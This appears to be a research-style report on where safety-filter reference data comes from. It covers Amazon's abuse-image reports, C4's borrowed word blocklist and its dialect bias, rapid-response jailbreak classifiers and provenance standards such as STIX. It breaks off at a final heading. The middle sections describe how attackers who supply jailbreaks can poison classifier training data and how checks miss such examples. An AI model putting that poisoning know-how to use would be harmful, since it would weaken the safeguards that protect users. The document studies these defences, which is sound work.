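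Pfefferkorn at first took all of Amazon's reports to be matches with real abuse images, which was also wrong. Amazon had told Bloomberg that its matching produced "a high percentage of false positives", and Amazon's own review in April confirmed this. Over nine months, the same reports had seemed to show a flood of AI-generated abuse, then a huge quantity of real abuse images in training data, and finally a few thousand real images among many harmless ones.

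NCMEC includes Amazon's reports in its total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, although it separates them from the rest. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is roughly 400,000, about six times the 67,000 reports in 2024. Readers who see only the full total may conclude that reports rose more than twentyfold.

Other companies scan their training data too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported possible abuse images, while Anthropic said it had not reported any from its training data. An NCMEC official described the other companies' reports as "a handful", but NCMEC later counted more than 12,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, of abuse material that companies had found in training data.

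### One threshold for two decisions

Amazon has not published its exact over-inclusive threshold, but a loose one was sensible for cleaning training data. Amazon lost less than 0.1% of the data to false matches, which would hardly make a model worse, whereas each abuse image left in the data could do real harm.

The same setting was poorly suited to deciding what to report. Amazon sent NCMEC about 250 false matches for every real abuse image. To make even half of its reports correct without missing any of the confirmed images, it would have had to cut false matches by more than 99%.

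Amazon could have removed everything that the loose threshold flagged, then had people check the matches before reporting them, as it already did for its photo storage service. At five seconds a picture, roughly the pace of Concentrix's moderators, 1,098,047 reviews would take about 1,525 hours, or 38 working weeks for one person. The work would actually take longer, since reviewers need breaks and some of the files were videos, but a company of Amazon's size could have afforded it.

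Amazon now has people review matches from the public web before it submits them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), which summarises an August letter from NCMEC. Amazon also added filtering to reduce false matches.

If a company had added all the matches in the old reports to an image bank, or trained a classifier on them as examples of abuse, almost every entry in the resulting reference set would have been wrong. Companies do build banks from material their systems have flagged, so a record of whether a person confirmed each match matters long after the original decision.

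### Reports without a source

Even the correct reports were of little use because Amazon had left out nearly everything an investigator would need. An NCMEC employee told Pfefferkorn that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC therefore could not check whether a match was right. It learned about the false positives only about a week before Bloomberg published its story.

In an ordinary report, a company names the account that uploaded a picture and gives some indication of where the user is, so that NCMEC can pass the case to the right police force. A picture that software has copied from a public website has no such user. NCMEC needs the web address instead, so that it can ask the site's host to remove the picture. NCMEC sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the pictures came down after 2.6 days on average. Without an address, it had nobody to notify, and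 the picture might have stayed online.

Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that nothing could be done with Amazon's reports. The law does not require companies to include the details that Amazon left out.

Amazon said it did not have the information. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would not be actionable, because the scanned data came from third parties. It had set up a separate reporting channel so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

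NCMEC's account was less favorable to Amazon. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), an Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. If so, the details were missing at least partly because Amazon chose to design its systems that way.

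Later events support NCMEC's account. In April, Amazon told the Senate committee's chairman that it had given NCMEC web addresses, where available, for the images it had confirmed. Amazon's staff had also reviewed more than a million matches, so the company must have kept the files or been able to retrieve them. So at least some of the information that would have made the reports useful was recoverable.

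A company has good reason not to keep an illegal picture longer than necessary, but that is no reason to discard the web address it came from. The address takes up little space and shows nothing of the abuse. The company has to save it when it first collects the picture, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. Amazon's reports now include source addresses and file names as well as the files themselves.

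### A word list written for a search box

The word list used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a widely used text collection, was originally written for an unrelated purpose.

The list came from Shutterstock, a stock photography company. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that the company used it to filter suggestions from its autocomplete and recommendation systems. Anyone could propose additions. Shutterstock admitted that the choice of words was subjective and described its test as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?"

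That is a reasonable test for a search box, where a mistake only means the user has to type a few more letters. If the list stops Shutterstock from suggesting "sex", a customer who wants pictures for an article on sex education can still type the word.

C4's builders started with the April 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, a small non-profit whose archive of web pages has become one of the most important sources of AI training data (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). They removed every document that contained any word on the list of banned words, so a medical article with a single use of "sex" was removed just like a pornographic story. Developers then trained language models, including T5 and the Switch Transformer, on what was left.

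*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect by rebuilding C4 without the word filter and comparing the two versions:

| | Without the word filter | With the word filter |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million |
| Tokens (words or parts of words) | 198 billion | 156 billion |

The filter removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the removed documents were, on average, about three times as long as those that remained.

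A rule that rejects a document for a single listed word is more likely to reject long documents than short ones. If a harmless writer uses a listed word once in every 100,000 words on average, and the uses are independent, a document of *n* words has a 1 − 0.99999ⁿ chance of removal. That is about 0.5% for a 500-word news story and 39% for a 50,000-word book. Shutterstock had no reason to worry about this because search queries are short.

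### Whose writing the list removed

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into groups by the words they contained. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. A good many of the remaining 69% were evidently harmless, though not necessarily all, since the list was also meant to catch slurs and obscene language.

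The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed documents and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several were about subjects such as same-sex marriage. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, and they imply that most of the removed documents that mentioned either word were the kind of text the builders wanted to exclude.

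Dodge and colleagues then estimated which variety of English each document was in, using a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data:

| Most likely variety of English | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The gap is very large, though the method may exaggerate it. If the model learned from tweets that a banned word is typical of African American English, it will tend to classify documents containing that word as African American English, and the filter will remove those same documents. The figures also describe a document's language, not its author's race, which Dodge and colleagues thought it would be wrong to guess.

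The word list is also only part of the reason C4 contains so little African American English. After filtering, 0.07% of its documents were in that dialect. Adding back the 42% of such documents that the filter removed would raise the share to only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must have other causes, such as the choice of websites, C4's other filters or a model that fails to recognise the dialect in longer texts.

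Still, the filter removed much of what was already a small amount of text, and Dodge and colleagues warned that models trained on C4 would work less well for the people whose writing was missing. They recommended against using blocklists to filter text from the web. Writers can be hateful without using any listed word, and whether a word is offensive depends on who says it and to whom.

Anyone could read the list, which was an advantage over most of the reference sets that companies use to detect abuse. Because C4's filtering scripts were also public, outsiders could repeat the filtering and count what it had removed. But their findings could not fix models that developers had already trained, and taking a word off Shutterstock's list today would not restore any documents to C4.

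### Borrowed lists of web addresses

Some later collections filter by web address instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a new version of OSCAR, a multilingual text collection. The new version's adult content filter is based on a blocklist called UT1, whose adult section has about 3.7 million entries. People and software both contribute to the blocklist, and its curator, Fabrice Prigent, updates it two or three times a week.

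An address list avoids some of the problems of a word list. A medical site can discuss sex without being removed, and long documents are no more likely to be removed than short ones. Regular updates also help limit drift.

But UT1 is also a borrowed list, usually used to control internet access in schools. It includes some social networks and other sites where users *may* post adult material. A school can reasonably block such a site altogether, since pupils lose little by not visiting it during lessons, but developers who exclude it from a language model's training data may lose millions of ordinary conversations.

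The makers of today's leading language models disclose few details of their training data, so little is publicly known about which filters they use. They may use word lists, address lists, trained classifiers or some combination. A classifier can take a whole passage into account, but its developers still have to choose and label the examples it learns from.

New users of any filter can test it with little effort by reading some of what it removes. If C4's builders had read 20 of the removed documents at random, they could have expected about 14 to come from groups that were not largely sexual. That would have been a good reason to look more closely before discarding 30 million documents.

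## Classifiers retrained on examples of misuse

C4's builders ran a fixed word list over their collection once. Companies that offer AI language models to the public have to keep updating their filters, because users keep finding new *jailbreaks*, requests phrased to get an answer the model should refuse. When a company catches a jailbreak, it can add it to its safety classifier's training data and retrain the classifier.

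When a classifier is retrained on examples of misuse, its training data becomes a reference set that grows with each new attack. Unusually, many of the examples come from people who want the classifier to fail.

### Rapid response

In 2024, even the best new defences against jailbreaks sometimes failed within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a different approach, in which a company accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to block each new kind soon after it appears. The procedure has four steps:

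1. The company discovers, after the event, that a jailbreak has worked.
2. A language model writes many variants of it in the same style.
3. Developers combine the variants with ordinary harmless requests to make a training set.
4. They retrain the classifier that screens users' requests.

The researchers tried six known types of jailbreak on three language models, including GPT-4o, with a version of Meta's Llama Guard as the classifier. They generated 1,000 variants for each type, so when they had one example of each, six originals became up to 6,000 training examples.

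Retraining on one example of each type cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by 99.6% on average, and of modified attacks that were not in the training data by 93.6%. When the researchers trained on all the variants, 1.3% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 12% when they trained on repeated copies of the originals instead.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the test probably understated the increase. The harmless requests for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the classifier was tested on the same kind of request it was trained on. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the result.

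They also tried four other methods, two of which would have been much easier to audit. In one, a language model wrote text patterns that blocked matching requests, and an engineer could read each pattern. In the other, the classifier received the five stored examples most similar to each new request, so an engineer could look up those five after a bad decision. The text patterns worked well against attacks of the same type but much less well against modified ones. Retraining worked best overall, but a company that chooses it can't trace errors in these ways.

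Rapid response also requires the first attack to succeed before anyone can learn from it, and better training cannot remove this limit. Peng and colleagues warn that the approach may be inadequate on its own if a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

### What Anthropic does with it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this method for classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts that testers had written to get past an earlier classifier. Staff sorted the prompts by date, trained a new classifier on variants of the first half and tested it on the second half. The share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

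Splitting the prompts by date made sense because a real classifier has to deal with attacks that come after its training data. But the testers had written the second half against the old classifier. People facing the new one would see what it blocked and try something else, so the real improvement is probably smaller than measured.

Building the new classifier took 30–40 minutes and evaluating it took another one or two hours, though putting it into service could take days longer. After the update, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic expected that training on more harmless biology text would probably reduce these errors, but did not report trying it.

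Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The company then trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report, and access resumed on 1 July.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often. It said that much weaker models could do everything the report had demonstrated, so some programmers now face extra interruptions from a fix for a gap that Anthropic considered minor.

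In this case the contributor was a large company whose staff could answer questions about their report. Anthropic has since opened a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks, and it is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. It leaves out where the example came from, which is reasonable for deciding how urgently to act, but the team that retrains the classifier also needs to know the origin.

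Less is public about what other companies do. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has proposed similar methods for AI agents.

### When attackers write the training data

Anyone who attacks a model that uses rapid response may end up contributing training examples to its classifier. The company labels these examples as harmful, but the attacker chooses the words. Huang and colleagues found that a small share of contaminated examples can make such a classifier block harmless requests and miss harmful ones.

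The usual check, in which a reviewer confirms that an example is harmful, offers limited protection. As with the doctored printer files, the reviewer can be right about the harm without knowing whether the example is safe to train the classifier on.

Generating variants of each example makes the problem worse, because it increases the influence of whoever supplied the original. Suppose a company has 50,000 training examples and catches 20 new jailbreaks in a week, five from one account and one each from 15 others. If the company replaces each jailbreak with 1,000 variants, the first account's five jailbreaks become 5,000 training examples.

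| How the company adds the new jailbreaks | Examples from the busiest account | Whole training set | Account's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 5 | 50,020 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 variants of each | 5,000 | 70,000 | 7.1% |
| 1,000 variants of each, but at most 1,000 per account | 1,000 | 66,000 | 1.5% |

Generating variants raises the account's share about 700-fold. In general, if an account supplies *n* of the *N* new jailbreaks, the company makes *k* variants of each and the existing set has *B* examples, the account's share is:

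*nk* ÷ (*B* + *Nk*)

As *k* grows, the existing examples matter less, and the share approaches *n* ÷ *N*, which is 25% here. A cap per source prevents this by limiting the account to a fixed number of examples, however many jailbreaks it supplies.

The cap need not weaken the defence much. If all five jailbreaks are of the same type, the classifier can still train on 1,000 variants of that type, which is as many as Peng and colleagues used for a whole type. If they are of five different types, each gets only 200, and the experiments suggest that the classifier will be somewhat worse at blocking them. The company could raise the cap for a source once its staff have examined the examples closely or an unrelated source has reported the same technique.

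A cap also depends on knowing which examples share a source. If the five jailbreaks had come from one person using five accounts, the company would have counted five sources and the cap would have changed nothing. A cap therefore works best for paid testers, whose identities the company knows, and worst for anonymous users, whom it has most reason to limit. There seems to be no published test of per-source caps in rapid response, so their benefits and drawbacks are still guesses.

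### What each source leaves behind

A company can get its examples of misuse in several ways, or it can have a model read the rules directly instead of training on its own examples. The choice affects what someone could later find out about a bad decision.

| Source | What a developer can trace | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| User reports and monitored conversations | The account, the date and the original text, while the company keeps them | Who controls the account, and attacks that nobody noticed |
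| Paid testers | The person, the task and the payment | How people behave when they are not working for a reward |
| Public collections | The collection and its version | Who wrote each item, and often who judged it |
| Text generated from written rules | The rule, the model that wrote the text and the date | Attacks that the authors of the rules did not foresee |
| A policy that a model reads at run time | The exact wording in force and the model's stated reasons | How the model learned to interpret policies |

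Monitoring gives the most realistic examples, but privacy limits how long a company can keep the evidence. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days so that staff can find new attacks and reduce false alarms, then deletes it in almost all cases. It logs each time a person looks at the data. If users discover six weeks after an update that a classifier is blocking their work, the conversation that prompted the update may be gone. The company can still keep a short provenance record of the date, channel, type of attack and reviewer without storing what the user wrote.

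Paid testers are easier to trace. When Anthropic introduced these protections, it selected testers from applicants and offered them $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous questions. A bounty like this produces plenty of harmful examples, but testers have no reason to report harmless questions that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company will use customers' feedback to find such questions. Also paying biologists and programmers to look for them would probably produce a more balanced set of examples.

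Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Examples found this way are the hardest to trace, because the firm may know where someone posted the text but not who wrote it or how many people had changed it first.

Public collections mostly supply the harmless half of the training data, whose origin gets less attention. WildChat consists of real requests that its makers filtered with two automatic tools. When a developer uses a WildChat request as a harmless example, the label may therefore come from another classifier, as with the copied antivirus verdicts. If both tools missed a harmful request, every developer who trains on the collection will teach their classifier that such requests are acceptable.

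### Examples written from rules

Anthropic's main classifiers start from written rules rather than from attacks that have been caught. The company calls them constitutional classifiers, after the "constitution" that contains the rules. Anthropic says its staff first describe three kinds of use: those it prohibits, those that touch on a dangerous subject but may be acceptable, and those that are clearly fine. A language model then writes example requests and answers of each kind, and developers train the classifier on them.

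In automated tests of the first version, Anthropic found that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unprotected model and 4.4% against a protected one, with no statistically significant rise in refusals of real users' requests. So a company can greatly reduce successful jailbreaks without training on examples that attackers wrote.

This kind of training data can also have an unusually complete history. If developers label each example with the rule that produced it, they can deal with drift when the company changes a rule by deleting the examples that came from the old wording, generating new ones and retraining. A curator of images can't do this if only a moderator knows why a picture was banked.

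An example can have a known source and still be wrong. If the model that writes the examples misinterprets a rule about, say, vaccine research, it may produce hundreds of examples with the same mistake. Because these examples are consistent with each other, a reviewer who reads only a few from each rule may not notice the mistake, but the reviewer can correct all of them by rewriting one sentence of the rule.

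The rules also contain little about how people will disguise their requests, so Anthropic still uses rapid response. Once developers add variants of caught jailbreaks, some of the training data comes from written rules and some from attackers. Recording the origin of each example takes almost no effort when it is added, but may be impossible later.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a model that developers can run themselves, and it reads a policy of their choosing each time it judges an item. To change what it blocks, they edit the policy, which takes effect on the next request without retraining. If they save each version, they can look up which rules applied to a disputed decision.

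Having a model classify from a written policy removes the developer's own training set as a place for contaminated examples to enter, but the model still learned to read policies from somebody else's training data. Its explanation of a decision may also not reflect what caused the decision. If developers paste caught jailbreaks into the policy as illustrations, they bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, though a few examples in a document are much easier to inspect than thousands in a training set.

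### Holding examples back and approving them

A company can put new examples in quarantine, a separate store that the training software does not read, until someone has checked them.

Huang and colleagues tested one such check, in which a language model inspected each example before use. It missed about 10% of the contaminated examples and wrongly rejected about 4% of the clean ones. If 20 of 1,000 incoming examples were contaminated, it would therefore let through about two of the 20 and reject about 37 clean ones. That is a large improvement, but multiplying each example a thousandfold would then turn the two into 2,000, so screening works better with a cap. An attacker who knew about the check might also get more past it.

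Staff could then review the 55 or so rejected examples by hand and recover the good ones, but they would have a harder time finding the two that had passed. Reading a sample of the variants before training would help, since the classifier learns from those. If a variant looks like an ordinary question about cooking, something has gone wrong, whatever the original looked like.

Separate approval means that the person who collects an example cannot also admit it to the training set. Anthropic already uses two-party authorisation to protect its models from theft, and the same principle could apply here. It would guard against a careless or bribed employee, and against a team under pressure to close a gap quickly. For classifier examples, this seems to be only a proposal, with no published evidence of how many mistakes it catches. The Dutch police reviewers tended to agree with votes they could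 see, which suggests that the second person should decide before learning the first person's view.

### Testing on ordinary requests

Companies have tested this control more thoroughly than the others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of several classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests. Before relying on the final system, they ran it in *shadow deployment*, in which it classified real users' conversations but its decisions had no effect. It flagged 0.05% of them, compared with 0.38% for the first version.

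Shadow deployment is a better test than a public collection because it uses customers' real requests. Developers can also run the old and new classifiers side by side and read the conversations that the two classify differently, which is where a bad update should show up.

An overall rate can still hide a serious fault. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a particular branch of biology, and an update makes the classifier block all of them. The overall rate rises from 0.05% to at most 0.06%, which looks like noise, but the biologists can't use the model at all. A test on 1,000 random requests would have only about a 10% chance of including one of theirs. A separate test with 100 harmless questions from each subject would reveal the problem. Anthropic tested one subject, biology, separately, and the result was much worse than the overall figures.

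The questions should come from a different source than the training data, because a shared source makes the test easier, as it did when rapid response was tested on WildChat. Developers should also hide the questions from contributors, who could otherwise learn which mistakes the company looks for.

A test is useful only if the company is prepared to act on the result. Anthropic knew that the June classifier flagged more harmless coding requests but released it anyway, when the model's return depended on a fix. That may well have been the right decision, and the damage was limited because blocked requests went to an older model instead of going unanswered. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

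More time would allow more careful tests. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up. A pause helps with unreleased models, but when someone finds a jailbreak for a model already in use, developers still have to choose between a quick update and a well-tested one.

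### Going back to an earlier version

If an updated classifier performs badly, the company can quickly return to the previous version, provided it has kept a copy. This restores service to people whose harmless requests the new version was blocking, but it also allows any misuse that only the new version blocked. In June, going back would have allowed the technique that had led the government to act.

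Removing the faulty examples and retraining is usually better. That requires a record of which originals went into each version and which variants came from each original. With that record, a developer who finds a contaminated jailbreak can delete it and all its variants, then, at the speeds Anthropic reported, build and evaluate a clean classifier within three hours. The language models trained on C4, by contrast, cost far too much to retrain over a few bad documents.

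The records help even when nobody knows which examples caused a fault. Suppose the classifier began to block questions about vaccines after an update that contained 20 batches of new examples. The developers can retrain it without half of the batches, see whether the fault disappears, and then repeat the process with whichever half contains the cause. Five rounds are enough, because five halvings can isolate one batch among as many as 32. If each version takes 40 minutes to build and two hours to evaluate, the search takes a little over 13 hours, or much less if they test only the vaccine questions each time.

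This assumes that a single batch caused the fault. If several batches from the same attacker contributed, removing half of them might reduce the fault without eliminating it, which would make the search results hard to interpret. Dividing the examples by contributor instead of by date would avoid this problem, provided the company had recorded who contributed them. Rollback and this search method are standard practice in software engineering, but no company seems to have published a trial of either on a contaminated safety classifier.

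## General data provenance standards applied to reference entries

Developers can undo a bad classifier update only if they know where its examples came from, and curators of hash lists need much the same information to trace a wrong entry. So far each organisation has mostly decided for itself what to record. NCMEC's sharing interface, for instance, has no field for an entry's reviewers.

Several general standards could give curators a common format, although they were written for other uses. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) is advice from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, wrote a standard for describing datasets, which the standards organisation OASIS is now developing further. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the data used to develop high-risk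 AI systems. STIX 2.1, also from OASIS, is a format for exchanging information about cyberattacks.

| Standard | Status in December 2026 | What a record must contain | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' advice | Published in May 2025 | No fixed fields | Nobody |
| OASIS dataset standard | Draft, with public comments closed in June 2026 | Basic facts about a whole dataset | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
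| Article 10 | Law, but not yet applicable | No fixed fields | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| STIX 2.1 | Finished standard since June 2021 | Eight fields for each indicator | Anyone who claims to conform to it |

### What the security agencies recommend

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, was one of the six authors. Its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice. The main recommendation on provenance is to keep a signed database of where data came from and how it has changed. People should be able to add records but not alter old ones, and whoever changes the data should sign the change.

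The agencies also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset contained nothing malicious or inaccurate when they published it. Organisations that use other people's data should strongly consider requiring such a certificate. But the agencies don't list the fields a record should contain, so two curators could follow the advice and still keep records that nobody could compare.

A simple record can do much to counter one attack that the agencies describe. Some datasets, including LAION's, contain web addresses instead of pictures. When a website's domain registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and put different pictures at the same addresses. According to NSA and its partners, an attacker could spend as little as $60 to buy enough domains to poison one such dataset. They recommend that the curator publish a cryptographic hash of each original file, so that people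 who download the files later can discard any that have changed. This will also discard some pictures that a website has merely resized, but the protection is worth that small loss.

Some of the other advice suits reference sets less well. The agencies suggest that developers who collect data from the web should trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. But many of those websites may have copied the caption from one source, as can happen with antivirus verdicts. The agencies also suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance probably comes from changes in the data it receives, and an abrupt one from an attack. This is an unreliable way for a curator to spot poisoning, because a new law can make thousands of entries wrong at once, and an attacker may submit only one false entry a week.

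### One record for a whole dataset

The Data & Trust Alliance proposed its data provenance standards in November 2023. Experts from 19 organisations had developed them, according to CMSWire's *Nothing is standard about standards*. In March 2025, OASIS (2025) announced a committee to build on version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's standards.

In the talk *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Bobbitt, the committee's co-chair, lists the eight subjects that the standards cover: source, lineage (what has happened to the data), legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. The basic information about a dataset includes its title, unique identifier, issuer, relevant dates, format, storage location and licence.

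Recording the intended use of reference data could prevent some serious mistakes. Shutterstock wrote its list of banned words to filter search suggestions, but the builders of C4 used it to delete whole documents. They might have thought harder before doing so if the list had come with a standard record of its purpose.

"Legal rights" covers only whether a company may use the data, but the user of a hash list also needs to know which law makes each picture illegal.

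The larger problem is that OASIS's *Call for Participation* describes records for databases, tables and columns, while each entry in a hash list is a row. A curator such as NCMEC could treat every picture as its own dataset, but it would then have to repeat the title, licence and storage location for millions of files. It makes more sense to write one OASIS record for the list and use another format for the entries.

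The committee that wrote the standard mostly deals with business data, which may explain this. It approved the first draft in May 2026 with six votes, all from employees of Cisco, IBM and Blue Street Data, according to the ballot in Bobbitt's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) gave the public until 12 June to respond. A curator of abuse hashes could have used that period to ask for records of individual entries.

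### Why Article 10 will reach few reference sets

Article 10 is the only one of the four that is legally binding. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage its training, validation and test data properly, which includes considering where the data came from, how people labelled it and what is missing. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

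These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product law already covers, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III, which include Article 10.

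Even after those dates, most curators will have no duties under it. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, but not social media moderation. Article 10 also concerns data for training and testing models, so it doesn't cover a hash list that software only searches for matches.

A classifier that flags harassment in employees' messages could well count as high-risk if an employer uses it to evaluate staff. Its developer would then need to know where the example messages came from. If a social network ran the same classifier on its users' posts, the developer would probably have no such duty.

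*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes a new Article 4a that allows companies to process sensitive personal data to address bias, if this is strictly necessary and anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough. This may help developers check, for example, whether a classifier wrongly flags one ethnic group's messages more often than another's.

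### What a STIX indicator carries

STIX comes closest to a provenance record for a single entry. Security companies use it to exchange *indicators*, which are patterns that suggest an attack when they appear on a computer or network. A pattern can be the hash of a malicious file, so a collection of STIX indicators can work as a hash list. OASIS (2021) based the format partly on work by the US Department of Homeland Security.

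OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), a version with draft corrections, sets out the fields. The eight required ones are the type of object, the version of STIX, an identifier, the time of creation, the time of the latest change, the pattern, the language of the pattern and the time from which it is valid. Everything about who stands behind the indicator, and how firmly, is optional:

| Information | STIX field | If the creator leaves it out |
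|---|---|---|
| Creator | `created_by_ref` | The source is undefined |
| Confidence | `confidence`, a whole number from 0 to 100 | The confidence is unspecified |
| Expiry | `valid_until` | The indicator has no end date |
| Revocation | `revoked` | The indicator still stands |

An invented case shows how these fields work together. An antivirus company mistakes a harmless printer driver for malware:

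1. On 2 March the company publishes an indicator with the driver's hash, a confidence of 70 and an expiry date of 2 June.
2. On 5 March a rival examines the driver. It can't edit the indicator, because only the creator may do that. Instead it publishes an *Opinion*, a separate object that records strong disagreement and gives the reasons.
3. On 6 March the first company looks again and marks the indicator as revoked. The time of the latest change moves to 6 March, but the time of creation stays the same.
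4. A customer's software downloads the new version and stops blocking the driver.

The last step is not guaranteed, because OASIS lets each program's developers decide what to do with revoked data. Revocation is also permanent, so if the company revokes a correct indicator by mistake, it has to publish a new one under a new identifier.

Even if nobody had noticed the mistake, the indicator would have expired in June. Expiry dates work well for network addresses, which may soon belong to someone else, but badly for illegal pictures, which remain illegal. A curator who put expiry dates on abuse hashes would have to keep renewing them, and every missed renewal would let a picture through. A review date would be safer because the entry would stay in force until somebody looked at it again, but STIX has no field for one.

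STIX also requires a company that passes on an indicator unchanged to keep the original identifier and creator. If the company changes the indicator, it must publish the result as a new one and should link it to the original as "derived from" it. Researchers could use these links to count ten copied verdicts as one judgement. But if a company copies a rival's verdict into an indicator it writes from scratch, there is no link unless the company adds one, which it is unlikely to do if it wants to hide the copying.

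The confidence figure is only the creator's estimate, and one company may give 70 to an indicator that another would give 90. Recipients could test a company's figures by checking how many of its indicators at each confidence level were later revoked. Their software would also have to use the figure, unlike the system that reported a Verizon customer over an entry tagged "unconfirmed".

An indicator has no field for who reviewed it. Opinions and *Notes*, another kind of attached comment, can name the analysts who wrote them, so a company could attach a Note that lists the reviewers. But recipients couldn't count on finding one, and their software couldn't identify which names were reviewers.

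STIX also has limited support for matching images. Its suggested hash types include common cryptographic hashes and two that find similar files, but not the image hashes PDQ and PhotoDNA. Users can add other types, but a recipient's software may not recognise them. STIX's pattern language also can't express the kind of rule that perceptual matching needs, such as "differs in at most 30 of 256 positions".

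### A model record for one image hash

The organisations, people and picture in the example record below are imaginary. The curator is a British charity that lists illegal images of children.

| Field | Invented entry | Nearest field in an existing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Platform A, case 4471 | STIX creator, but only if Platform A publishes the entry itself |
| Legal ground | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1, under version 7 of the curator's guidelines | None |
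| Reviewers | R17 on 4 March 2026 and R42 on 5 March, neither of whom saw the other's answer | None |
| Hash method and version | PDQ, 256 bits, software version 2.1 | STIX hash type, without the software version |
| Holder of the source file | The curator's secure archive, file 90318 | OASIS storage location, for a whole dataset |
| Approver | A03, who was not one of the reviewers, on 6 March 2026 | None |
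| Review date | 6 March 2028, or sooner if the law changes | None |
| Disputes | Platform C objected on 9 May 2026, and R08 re-examined the file and upheld the entry on 11 May | STIX Opinion for the objection, none for the outcome |
| Recipients | 41 companies, beginning with version 312 of the list | None |

No standard has a field for the legal ground, the reviewers, the approver, the review date or the recipients. Following the agencies' advice would add the approver's signature, and Article 10 would require some developers to pay attention to origin and labelling, but neither provides a field for any of these details.

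A curator often needs these fields to correct a mistake. If the curator learns that R17 was clicking the wrong button on the afternoon of 4 March, they can find every picture R17 approved that day. The curator can also find the entries to reconsider after a change in the law, and can ask all 41 recipients of an incorrect entry to confirm that they have deleted it.

The software version matters for similar reasons. If version 2.1 had a bug, the curator could recalculate only the hashes that version produced, as long as somebody still had the files.

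PROV-DM, a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium's Provenance Working Group, could describe the people missing from an entry's record. It records things, the activities that produced them and the people responsible for those activities. R17 would be responsible for a review and A03 for an approval. PROV-DM provides the vocabulary, but a curator still has to set the rule that every entry needs two reviews and an approval.

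The easiest solution is probably to extend STIX, which lets groups of users add their own fields. An industry group such as the Tech Coalition could write an extension for images that adds the missing fields from the table. Existing STIX software could still read the rest of the record.

Curators would still have no obligation to use such a standard. In its codes, Ofcom asks platforms for statistics and written reviews, but not for a record of each entry. Contracts seem more promising, because a large platform that takes hashes from several curators could make good records a condition of using their lists. The agencies' advice about requiring certificates also supports this approach.

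### What a signature proves

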